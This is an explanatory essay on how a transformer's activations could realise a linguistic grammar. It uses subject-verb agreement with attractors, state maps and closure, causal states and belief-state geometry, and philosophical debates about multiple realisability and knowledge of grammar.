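# From neural states to grammars: how a network can realise a linguistic description, and what the description leaves out

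## Grammars, neural states and the gap between them

In linguistics, a grammar is a finite set of rules or constraints that assigns structures to the sentences of a language. It is stated in terms such as noun phrase, subject and plural, not in terms of neurons, firing rates or the numbers inside an artificial network. Yet people speak English using neurons, and language models produce it by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Linguists and philosophers of mind have long asked how a grammar can be true of such a system, and what somebody would have to check before claiming that it is. Neural networks trained on text have renewed interest in these questions, because researchers can read and overwrite every internal state of a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

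The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" illustrates most of what is at issue. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used it in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to introduce a test of neural networks that others have since repeated many times. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, the noun that the rest of the subject phrase modifies. Here the head is "keys", so the verb is "are". The noun next to the verb, "cabinet", is singular but doesn't affect the verb. Linzen and colleagues call a noun that comes between the head and the verb and differs from the head in number an agreement attractor. A system that made the verb agree with the most recent noun would choose "is" here, and would be wrong whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor.

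Sentences with attractors are uncommon in ordinary text. When Linzen and colleagues gave a network just the common nouns before the verb, in order, it still chose the wrong number for the verb in only 4.2% of cases drawn from Wikipedia. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of grammatical structure, and most of the evidence has to come from sentences with attractors.

### A small grammar

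Five rules are enough for the example:

```
S      →  NP[n] VP[n]
NP[n]  →  Det N[n]
NP[n]  →  Det N[n] PP
PP     →  P NP[m]
VP[n]  →  V[n] PP
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, PP for prepositional phrase, Det for determiner, N for noun, V for verb and P for preposition. The letters n and m each stand for singular (sg) or plural (pl), and each keeps the same value throughout a rule. A word list completes the grammar: "the" is a Det; "to" and "on" are Ps; "key", "cabinet" and "table" are N[sg], and their plurals are N[pl]; "is" is V[sg] and "are" is V[pl].

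These are rewriting rules, which the linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), took to be the natural mechanism for generating sentence structures. One starts with S, replaces a symbol on the left of an arrow with the string on the right, and goes on until only words remain. The record of the replacements is a tree:

```
S
├─ NP[pl]
│  ├─ Det    the
│  ├─ N[pl]  keys
│  └─ PP
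│     ├─ P   to
│     └─ NP[sg]
│        ├─ Det    the
│        └─ N[sg]  cabinet
└─ VP[pl]
   ├─ V[pl]  are
   └─ PP
      ├─ P   on
      └─ NP[sg]
         ├─ Det    the
         └─ N[sg]  table
```

The third rule makes "keys" the head. The whole noun phrase takes its number n from the noun directly beneath it. The number of "cabinet" is the m of the fourth rule, and m does not appear on the left of that arrow, so it has no route up to the verb. Distance plays no part. A PP can contain an NP that contains another PP, and the subject can grow without limit while the verb still depends on the first noun. (The grammar also generates "The table on the keys is to the cabinet", which is grammatical, if not much use.)

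### What a transformer holds at the same point

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) describes for readers outside computer science. The most common kind learns by predicting the next word of a text. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the actual next word and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody gives the network syntax trees or labels such as "subject".

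Strictly, the network works on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words; in the running example each word is one token. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing hᵢ for the vector at position i, the steps for a layer with one attention head are:

```
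uᵢ      =  hᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ W hⱼ     (sum over positions j up to i)
new hᵢ  =  uᵢ + F(uᵢ)
```

The first line is attention, which brings information to position i from that position and the ones before it. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to one, and the network computes them afresh from the vectors for each text, whereas W is a table of numbers fixed in training. A real layer has many such heads working in parallel; the largest version of GPT-3, as Millière notes, has 96 in each of its 96 layers. The second line is the feed-forward step. F is a small network that works on each position separately, so it can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in more from elsewhere. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

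The numbers in these vectors are the network's activations. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Counting one vector per word per layer, it computes 5 × 12 × 768 = 46,080 activations to process "The keys to the cabinet". None is labelled "plural" or "head". The choice between "is" and "are" depends on the final vector at the position of "cabinet", so if the model chooses "are" because "keys" is plural, information about "keys" must have reached the position of a singular noun three words later.

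*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a pilot experiment that shows this happening in a very small transformer, with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 64 numbers. The model was trained on template sentences with up to three attractors and a marker at the end where the verb belongs. Over four training runs it chose the right grammatical number 99.2 to 99.4% of the time, however many attractors there were. In three of the runs, blocking a single attention link in the second layer, from the subject to the verb marker, reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Templates are much easier than English, but the result gives a concrete example of a route for number information.

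### Knowledge, use and levels of description

Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations, where memory limits, distraction and error also have an effect. A grammar describes competence, so linguists do not rewrite the grammar of English when people make agreement mistakes. Chomsky insisted that a grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". We cannot infer from the steps by which a grammar generates a sentence what steps a person goes through to utter or understand it.

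Attractors illustrate this distinction. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that they reliably affect human readers only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Readers can mistake the plural "cabinets" for the plural subject that "are" requires. The running example has the reverse arrangement, a plural subject and a singular attractor, and readers have little trouble with it. A theory of performance must explain this asymmetry, which is absent from the grammar.

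The distinction between having a rule and applying it reliably also matters for language models. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cites several studies in which models did worse on agreement when an attractor intervened, and raises the possibility that they rely on surface patterns and lack a general rule. Millière, however, reports that even BERT, a small transformer by later standards, was nearly perfect on the test of Linzen and colleagues, with no noticeable decline as the number of attractors increased. A model that makes errors may have the rule and apply it imperfectly, as people do, or it may have no rule. Error rates alone will rarely distinguish these cases, which is one reason to examine a model's internal states.

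A second set of distinctions comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who held that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels. His example is a cash register. The top level, which he called computational, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits how people expect prices to combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should not change the bill. The middle level covers representation and algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the physical device. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's circuits, and Marr mentions a machine built of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran a standard tic-tac-toe algorithm.

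In the running example, the top level pairs strings of words with trees, which determines that the verb is "are". The middle level would be a procedure for finding the tree or the verb, perhaps word by word from the left. The bottom level consists of neurons or computer chips. A transformer's activations are a level above the chips, since the same network can run on different hardware. They are low-level only compared with the grammar.

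Marr put Chomsky's grammar at the top level, calling it "a true computational theory", and many linguists have followed. This view is attractive because a grammar specifies which structure a sentence has and leaves open how anyone works it out. A linguist can therefore defend the five rules above without waiting for neuroscience, and the failure to find a rewriting step in the brain does not refute them. Mallory (2024), in *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level*, documents this consensus and rejects it, arguing that Marr's top level describes a process with inputs and outputs, while a grammar describes a state of knowledge.

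### One description, many mechanisms

Philosophers call the loose fit between levels multiple realisability. A state is multiply realisable if physically different states can each be a case of it. The usual example is pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that if mammals, birds and octopuses can all be in pain, pain is unlikely to be identical with any one physical-chemical state, because their nervous systems differ so much.

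In Zenon Pylyshyn's example, someone in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anybody who describes the caller as wanting the emergency number can predict that the next digit will almost certainly be another 1. Pylyshyn's point is that a description of nerve impulses and muscle contractions covers only one way of having learned the number and one way of moving a finger, so it misses what all such callers have in common. "Plural subject, plural verb" is a generalisation of the same kind. It holds for keys, cabinets and tables, even though each of them puts a network into a different state.

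Some philosophers reply that reduction can be local. Physicists reduce temperature to one property in gases and another in solids, and they count both reductions as successful. Pain might likewise be one kind of state in humans and another in molluscs. Local reduction seems right for networks, where researchers have to work out for each trained model which activations correspond to which grammatical property.

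Trained networks provide real examples of multiple realisation, which philosophers have often had to illustrate with imagined beings such as Martians. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers on the same simple prediction task from different random starting points. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, though their weights barely resembled one another. In each network, removing a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activation space reduced performance to chance, while keeping only that subspace preserved performance. The three subspaces lay at nearly right angles to one another, yet carried almost the same information (correlations near 0.99).

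Schiffman then looked for agreement in six pretrained language models of very different sizes and found, in the late layers of each, a single direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Reflecting the activations along this direction reverses the model's preference. In one example, after "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. This is good evidence that something in these models plays the part of "the subject is plural", but it doesn't show whether it does so within a tree like the one above.

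### Same sentences, different trees

Here is a second grammar, with the same word list:

```
S     →  Det N[n] R[n]
R[n]  →  P Det N[m] R[n]
R[n]  →  V[n] T
T     →  P Det N[m]
T     →  P Det N[m] T
```

R is whatever remains of the sentence after a noun, and it carries the number of the first noun along until the verb arrives. T is what follows the verb. This grammar generates exactly the same sentences as the first one, attractors and all. With most of the labels left out, the two structures for the running example are:

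```
first grammar:   [[the keys [to the cabinet]] [are [on the table]]]
second grammar:  [the keys [to the cabinet [are [on the table]]]]
```

Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate the same sentences, and strongly equivalent if they also assign them the same structures. These two grammars are only weakly equivalent. In the second, "the keys to the cabinet" is not a unit, but "to the cabinet are on the table" is. Linguists have good reason to prefer the first grammar, since "they" can replace "the keys to the cabinet" and the phrase also appears whole in "She lost the keys to the cabinet". Chomsky thought weak equivalence was of marginal interest because a grammar is supposed to capture how speakers understand a sentence as well as which strings they accept.

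The two grammars accept the same sentences, so no test of which sentences a system accepts can distinguish them. Schiffman's direction does not distinguish them either, because both grammars require the subject's number to be available at the verb, and a single direction could supply it to a system organised in either way.

Anyone who claims that a network or a brain realises a grammar, meaning that it is a lower-level system of which the grammar is true, must therefore answer three questions. How do its states group together, so that many different activation vectors all count as the one state "the subject is plural"? What makes the grouped description true of the mechanism, and not just a convenient summary of its output? And what does the grouping discard when it reduces 46,080 numbers to a small tree?

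## How many low-level states become one high-level state

The subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural, while the activations of even a small transformer can take an astronomical number of values. To say that a network is in the state "the subject is plural", we need a rule for deciding which activation vectors count as that state. The rule is a function τ (tau), called a state map, that takes a low-level state x and returns a high-level state τ(x), such as SINGULAR or PLURAL. The low-level states that τ sends to the same high-level state form an equivalence class. These classes form a partition, since each low-level state falls into exactly one of them.

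Partitions are easy to come by. Any function on the low-level states produces one, even a function that depends only on whether the third decimal of the first activation is odd. A partition is useful when one can follow the system from class to class without looking inside the classes, and this property is closure. Let F be the low-level update, so that the system goes from x to F(x, w) when it reads the word w. The partition is closed if there is also an update G for high-level states such that, for every x and w,

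```
τ(F(x, w))  =  G(τ(x), w)
```

In words, updating and then grouping gives the same result as grouping and then updating. As a diagram, with x′ for F(x, w):

```
τ(x)  ─────  G  ─────▶  τ(x′)
 ▲                        ▲
 │ τ                      │ τ
 │                        │
 x    ─────  F  ─────▶    x′
```

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, meaning that both routes from x to the top right corner end in the same place. We can check this by testing whether any two low-level states in the same class have successors in the same class after the same word. One pair that fails this test shows that no G exists.

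### An example in which closure fails

Take a system whose state consists of two numbers, h1 and h2. Let τ return SINGULAR if h1 is positive and PLURAL if h1 is negative. When a noun comes between the subject and the verb, the system replaces h1 with 0.9·h1 + 0.2·h2. It keeps most of h1, in other words, but lets in a little of h2. Here are two states that both count as SINGULAR:

```
(0.5, −0.8):   0.9 × 0.5  +  0.2 × (−0.8)  =   0.29    still SINGULAR
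(0.1, −0.8):   0.9 × 0.1  +  0.2 × (−0.8)  =  −0.07    now PLURAL
```

Closure fails because the same class has two different successors on the same input. Knowing only that the state is SINGULAR is not enough to predict which successor follows the noun.

How badly it fails depends on the range of h2. If h2 always lies between −1 and 1, the noun can shift h1 by at most 0.2. The sign of h1 then survives one noun whenever 0.9 times the size of h1 exceeds 0.2, which means h1 must be more than about 0.22 from zero. If h2 takes its worst value each time, h1 must start more than about 0.47 from zero to keep its sign through two nouns, and about 0.74 through three. Putting the doubtful states into a third class, WEAK, doesn't help, because SINGULAR still has two successors. The worst noun takes h1 from 0.9 to 0.61, which is still SINGULAR, but from 0.3 to 0.07, which is WEAK.

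Changing the mechanism does help. Suppose the system replaces h1 with tanh(3·h1 + 0.2·h2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If h1 starts at 0.2, even the worst possible series of nouns now takes it to 0.38, then 0.74, then 0.96. States with h1 at or above 0.2 therefore stay in that range, and by symmetry states with h1 at or below −0.2 stay in theirs. If the system never starts in the gap between them, the two classes are closed under any number of nouns. Digital electronics relies on the same effect, since each gate pushes a slightly low voltage back towards its full value.

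A recurrent network's low-level state is the single vector it carries forward as it reads one word at a time. A transformer's state includes the vectors at every position so far, because attention draws on all the earlier ones. For GPT-2 Small, this means all 46,080 activations from the running example, and each further word adds 9,216. A τ that uses only the latest position may well read off the subject's number correctly and still fail to be closed, because the next update also depends on vectors it leaves out.

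### Closure when the outcome is a matter of probability

Often the most a high-level description can offer is a probability. The standard setting is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A partition of a Markov chain is lumpable if the grouped system is again a Markov chain. The usual condition is that, for any classes A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

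```
sum of P(x → y) over all y in B   is the same for every x in A
```

Suppose an intervening noun flips a strongly singular state to plural 1% of the time and a weakly singular one 30% of the time. The condition fails, and the flip rate for SINGULAR as a whole depends on what share of the singular states are weak. The rate is 3.9% if a tenth are weak and 15.5% if half are.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) connects lumpability with the idea of software, a process that runs by its own rules whatever the hardware. It calls a high-level process informationally closed if knowing the low-level details would add nothing to predictions of its future. It also distinguishes strong lumpability, which depends only on the transition probabilities, from weak lumpability, which holds only for particular starting conditions and can be lost when they change. In a language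 model, a grouping of states might therefore work well on ordinary text but fail on sentences full of attractors, simply because those sentences put the model into weak states more often.

Closure alone is also too easy to satisfy. A map that sends every state to a single class is always closed. Rosas and colleagues give a less obvious example, a system with one component that is pure noise. Grouping the states by that component gives a closed description, because no further detail would help predict the noise. A good partition must therefore be closed and also keep the distinctions that matter, which can be defined in several ways.

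### Histories with the same continuations

In the theory of formal languages, the language itself determines which histories, or sequences of words read so far, count as different. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into complete sentences. In the small grammar of keys and cabinets, "The key" and "The key to the cabinets" have the same continuations, so they are equivalent. "The key" and "The keys" are not equivalent, because "is on the table" completes only the first.

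These classes are automatically closed, because if two histories have the same continuations, adding the same word to both gives two longer histories that also have the same continuations as each other. The number of classes is finite exactly when a finite automaton can recognise the language, a result from the 1950s known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them on each word. The smallest one that recognises the language has one state per class.

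The small grammar has twelve classes, plus one for strings that no continuation can rescue. Here is one history from each of the twelve:

```
(nothing yet)    the
the key          the keys
the key to       the keys to
the key to the   the keys to the
the key is       the key is on
the key is on the          the key is on the table
```

An automaton with these states stores the subject's grammatical number until the verb arrives, however many attractors come between them, and then discards it. In nested sentences such as "The keys that the man that the dogs follow wants are on the table", each unfinished clause adds another grammatical number to store. If nesting has no limit, there are infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton can distinguish them all.

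Some differences between classes appear only after several words, so comparing only the next word can miss them. After both "The key to" and "The keys to", the only possible next word is "the". The shortest continuation that separates the two histories is the three-word "the cabinet is", which can follow only the first.

### Histories with the same predicted future

Myhill–Nerode classes depend on what can follow, and ignore how likely it is. Computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems, takes the probabilities into account. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, define two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

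```
h ~ h′   if   P(future | h) = P(future | h′)   for futures of every length
```

The resulting classes are the causal states of the process. They are the limit of a series of finer and finer partitions. The first partition groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next word. The second splits any group whose members differ over the next two words, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. If the choice of later nouns doesn't depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, "The key to" and "The keys to" stay together in the first two partitions and separate in the third.

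The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up an ε-machine, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes as a deterministic finite-state machine with probabilities added. Causal states usually divide histories more finely than Myhill–Nerode classes do. "The key" and "The key to the cabinet" allow the same continuations, but a reader of real English would expect "to the" more strongly after "The key". According to Rosas and colleagues, causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all the power to predict the future, so splitting them further would not improve prediction.

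Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that they call these states "causal" in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. This can happen even when the first does not cause the second.

### States with the same effects

Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed causal feature learning to deal with this problem. It groups low-level states by what happens when somebody sets the system to each of them. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2015) gives the example of an observer responding to images that may contain horizontal and vertical bars. Horizontal bars cause the response. Vertical bars are only correlated with it, because a hidden factor tends to produce both the bars and the response. Sorting the images by how well they predict the response yields four classes, one for each combination of bars, while sorting them by the effect of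 showing them yields two, with and without a horizontal bar. The three prove that, apart from rare coincidences, each causal class is made up of whole predictive classes.

For a network, the definition puts two activation vectors in the same class if overwriting the present state with either one leads to the same probabilities for what comes next. It ignores features of the activations that accompany a plural subject in ordinary text but do not affect the verb, and there may be many of these. Experimenters can use the definition directly because they can overwrite activations at will. Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on two whole models, uses the same idea.

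### How much depends on the observer

All of these definitions start from a given set of words or outcomes. When the low-level states are continuous and the observer chooses the labels, that choice can determine what sort of machine the system appears to be.

Symbolic dynamics is the study of continuous systems through such labels. One divides the state space into cells and records the sequence of cells the system visits. Peter beim Graben and Harald Atmanspacher, who have applied the method to the relation between brain states and mental states, single out generating partitions, in which a long enough record determines the exact state. In *Complementarity in Classical Dynamical Systems* (2006), they show that other partitions generally lead to incompatible descriptions of the same system. They conclude that one should expect trouble from any partition chosen ad hoc.

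A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Take a number between 0 and 1, and at each step double it and drop whatever is in front of the decimal point: 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. One observer records only whether the number is below one half. If the starting point is random, the record looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. The past is no help in predicting it, so there is just one causal state. Another observer of the same system records whether the number is below one quarter (L) or not (H). Now the chance that the next label is L depends on how many Hs have come since the last L:

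```
Hs since the last L:     0     1     2     3     4     5     ...
chance of L next:       1/2    0    1/4   1/6   1/5   3/16   ...
```

The values in the second row never repeat, so this observer needs infinitely many causal states to describe a mechanism that the other observer describes with one.

John Kolen and Jordan Pollack used examples of this kind in *The Observers' Paradox* (1995) to argue that changing the method of observation can alter both the number of states a system seems to have and the class of grammar that seems to describe it. They concluded that neither is an intrinsic property of the system. By then, researchers had begun to extract automata from recurrent networks, usually by training a network on a formal language, clustering its state vectors and treating each cluster as a state. Kolen had warned in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that this procedure can produce an illusory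 automaton. Two vectors may be close enough to share a cluster and still lead to different outcomes later, as the states with h1 = 0.5 and h1 = 0.1 do above.

Closure partly answers Kolen and Pollack. In the doubling example, if we cut at one half, the next label's probabilities depend only on the present label (here, not even on that). This isn't true if we cut at one quarter, so the first partition fits the dynamics better, regardless of who is observing. But closure rarely leaves only one candidate. Rosas and colleagues show that a system's closed groupings form a hierarchy, from the most detailed to the trivial one with a single class, so a researcher still has to choose a level.

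Grouping by closeness remains common. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) average a network's activations over all occurrences of a word or category. They then count any vector within a certain distance of the average as a case of it, choosing the distance by testing 40 tolerance levels and keeping the one that best classifies the training data. The groups can affect the network's predictions. In a small recurrent network trained on repeating letters, replacing the current state with the state for another letter reliably changed the prediction to match. But the method doesn't require the members of a group to have successors in a common group, so closure would need a separate test.

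Llarena (2024), in *Automata in Space*, looked for something closer to closure. The networks had to solve very simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, for which an automaton needs two states. In the recurrent networks, the hidden vectors moved between points or regions of the space just as the automaton moves between its states. For the feed-forward networks, including transformers, the match appeared only after Llarena rewrote their computation as a sequence of smaller steps. These networks count the 1s and 0s all at once and have no natural order of states, so the sequence is partly Llarena's contribution.

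### Testing the classes from outside

One can also test whether a model respects the classes without looking at its activations, by comparing the continuations it accepts after two histories. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two such tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, and the model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and looks at the continuations that separate them, meaning those accepted after one history but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really separate the two states, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model reproduces.

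The tests are needed because a model can predict legal next tokens almost perfectly without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A model that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

In their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The true state consists of the current intersection and the destination. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

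| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe, a small model trained to identify the current intersection from the activations, was correct 99% of the time on the random-walk model. Yet for half the states, the random-walk model accepted different continuations depending on the route it had taken. Evidently, a network can have a τ that assigns activations to the right class even when the network's behaviour also depends on differences within that class.

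The compression test is strict. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%, and a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. Some failures may therefore reflect small fluctuations around the threshold. Vafa and colleagues also forced the models to take detours, which gives a better idea of the practical effect. When they replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8% for the model trained on shortest routes. The random-walk model still completed 97% of its journeys with half of its turns replaced, so its imperfect compression did little harm. The other models' inability to tell states apart seems to have been much more harmful.

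Training data made an equally large difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models, now several generations old, on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression, and the best compression score among the models was 0.53.

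In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which classes a model uses when it learns something new. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each true state, fine-tuned the model on a few examples and checked how it labelled the rest. A model that uses the true states should give the same label to histories that share a state and often give different labels to histories that don't. On a task with five positions in a line, transformers scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect. Several recurrent designs did better.

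All the models tended to make the mistake of treating different states alike when the same next tokens were legal in both. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors that did not change the set of legal moves. This bias favours the coarse partition that the definition of causal states starts from, which is based on the next token alone. A language model with this bias would have trouble telling "The key to" from "The keys to" when learning a new task.

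### Belief states inside transformers

Activations can hold more than this behaviour suggests. The evidence comes from transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states are invisible and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but not the current state can still keep track of how likely each state is. This list of probabilities is a belief state. If η is the present belief state, as a row of numbers, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief state follows from Bayes's rule:

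```
η′  =  η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)
```

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. At the start, an observer doesn't know which of the three steps comes next, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. But the observer now also knows that the token after that will be 0. The two histories therefore belong to different causal states, even though they give the same next-token prediction.

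The main experiments used small transformers with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state, and the points that can occur form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of activations and belief states, the mapped points collapsed to a single point, so fitting the map had not by itself produced the fractal.

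Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between activations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only poorly matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token, although they were visible only when the activations of all the layers were combined. This is compatible with the Othello results, because a linear map can find a distinction in the activations that fine-tuning on a few examples fails to use.

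The linear map in these experiments is a good τ, but Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the network uses the belief states to carry out the update. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the mechanism in a one-layer transformer. It finds that attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, with weights that shrink with distance, rather than applying Bayes's rule step by step. The result is a different fractal, which the feed-forward step then bends into the correct one. From one position to the next, the final vectors change as the update rule requires, but the vector at one position is not computed from the final vector at the position before. The diagram can therefore commute even though the earlier high-level state plays no part in producing the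 later one.

Belief states over many properties could become unmanageably large. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes with three-dimensional state spaces into one stream of tokens. A joint belief state varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate ones need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, where a joint representation would have needed 135. When the researchers added noise that made the processes impossible to separate without loss, the networks still used about ten dimensions at first and added more only later in training. This is encouraging for grammar because it suggests that a network might keep number, person and tense in separate places, each with its own τ. It also suggests that a network may at first ignore real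 connections between them.

These results are hard to extend to natural language, which has no known list of hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by having one language model write ordinary text while nudging its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from token to token and occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text learned the hidden variable. A linear map from its activations to the ideal belief states reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the correct state 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer. But a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit did not depend on learning how the states follow one another. The average activations for the eight states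 are better evidence that the model had learned the order. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true one fitted these averages best, and it did not stand out in the control models.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on real text, by looking for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In 5 of 13 promising groups, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. One of the five seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner changed the text as expected more often than it did in randomly assembled control groups. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The second-person corner was barely recognisable in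 the text, and this group predicted better than its best single feature only near the corners, not in the middle of the triangle, where uncertainty about the person would be represented.

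## What it takes to realise a grammar and not only its sentences

A system whose states fall into closed classes for singular and plural subjects could be using either of the small grammars given earlier, or neither. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated the general problem in 1972 with an example quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*. The boys in one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the boys in another learn it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose the two grammars generate exactly the same sentences, which makes them at least weakly equivalent. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both sets of rules fit what every boy says, but each set guides only the boys who learned it.

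The Danish case has an easy answer, because each boy studied a particular book and could probably recite some of it. Native speakers studied no such book, and few can state a rule that a linguist would accept. Perhaps a grammar merely describes their behaviour, as the equations of physics describe a cyclist rounding a corner. The cyclist need not know the equations, and writing them in an equivalent form doesn't imply any difference in the cyclist.

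Chomsky's reply starts from the claim that a grammar does more than pick out a set of sentences. Collins (2023), in *Generative linguistics*, explains this by distinguishing two ways to think of a function, as a set of pairs of inputs and outputs or as a procedure for getting from one to the other. The formulas (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 give the same pairs by different procedures. What speakers understand by a sentence is evidence about the procedure. "The shooting of the soldiers scared the tourists" can mean that the soldiers fired or that somebody shot them, whereas "The barking of the dogs scared the tourists" has only one reading. A list of English sentences would include both without explaining the difference. Such evidence can favour one tree over another, but to decide between two sets of rules that assign the same trees, we need to know something about the mechanism.

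### Three theories of a hundred sentences

In a paper published in 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans looked for the answer in the causes of what speakers do. His example is a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa", for instance, means that John is bald. Here are three theories that give each sentence the same meaning:

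```
List theory (100 axioms)
  "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald       one per sentence

Compositional theory (21 axioms)
  "a" refers to John                             one per name
  "F" is true of bald things                     one per predicate
  A sentence is true if and only if its
  predicate is true of what its name refers to   one in all

Folded theory (20 axioms)
  "a" refers to John                             one per name
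  "F" plus a name is true if and only if
  what the name refers to is bald                one per predicate
```

These theories assign meanings rather than structures, but they face Quine's problem just as grammars do. The three theories agree about every sentence, so what could make one of them, rather than the other two, true of a speaker?

Evans first argued that speakers do not believe the axioms. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from the family or slip it to an enemy, depending on what else that person believes and wants. A rat that has learnt to avoid the substance can do nothing else with what it has learnt. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, suspects that this argument is decisive, because a speaker's grasp of an axiom has even fewer uses than what the rat has learnt. It only helps to produce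 beliefs about what sentences mean, and it is hard to imagine a desire that would lead the speaker to use it for anything else.

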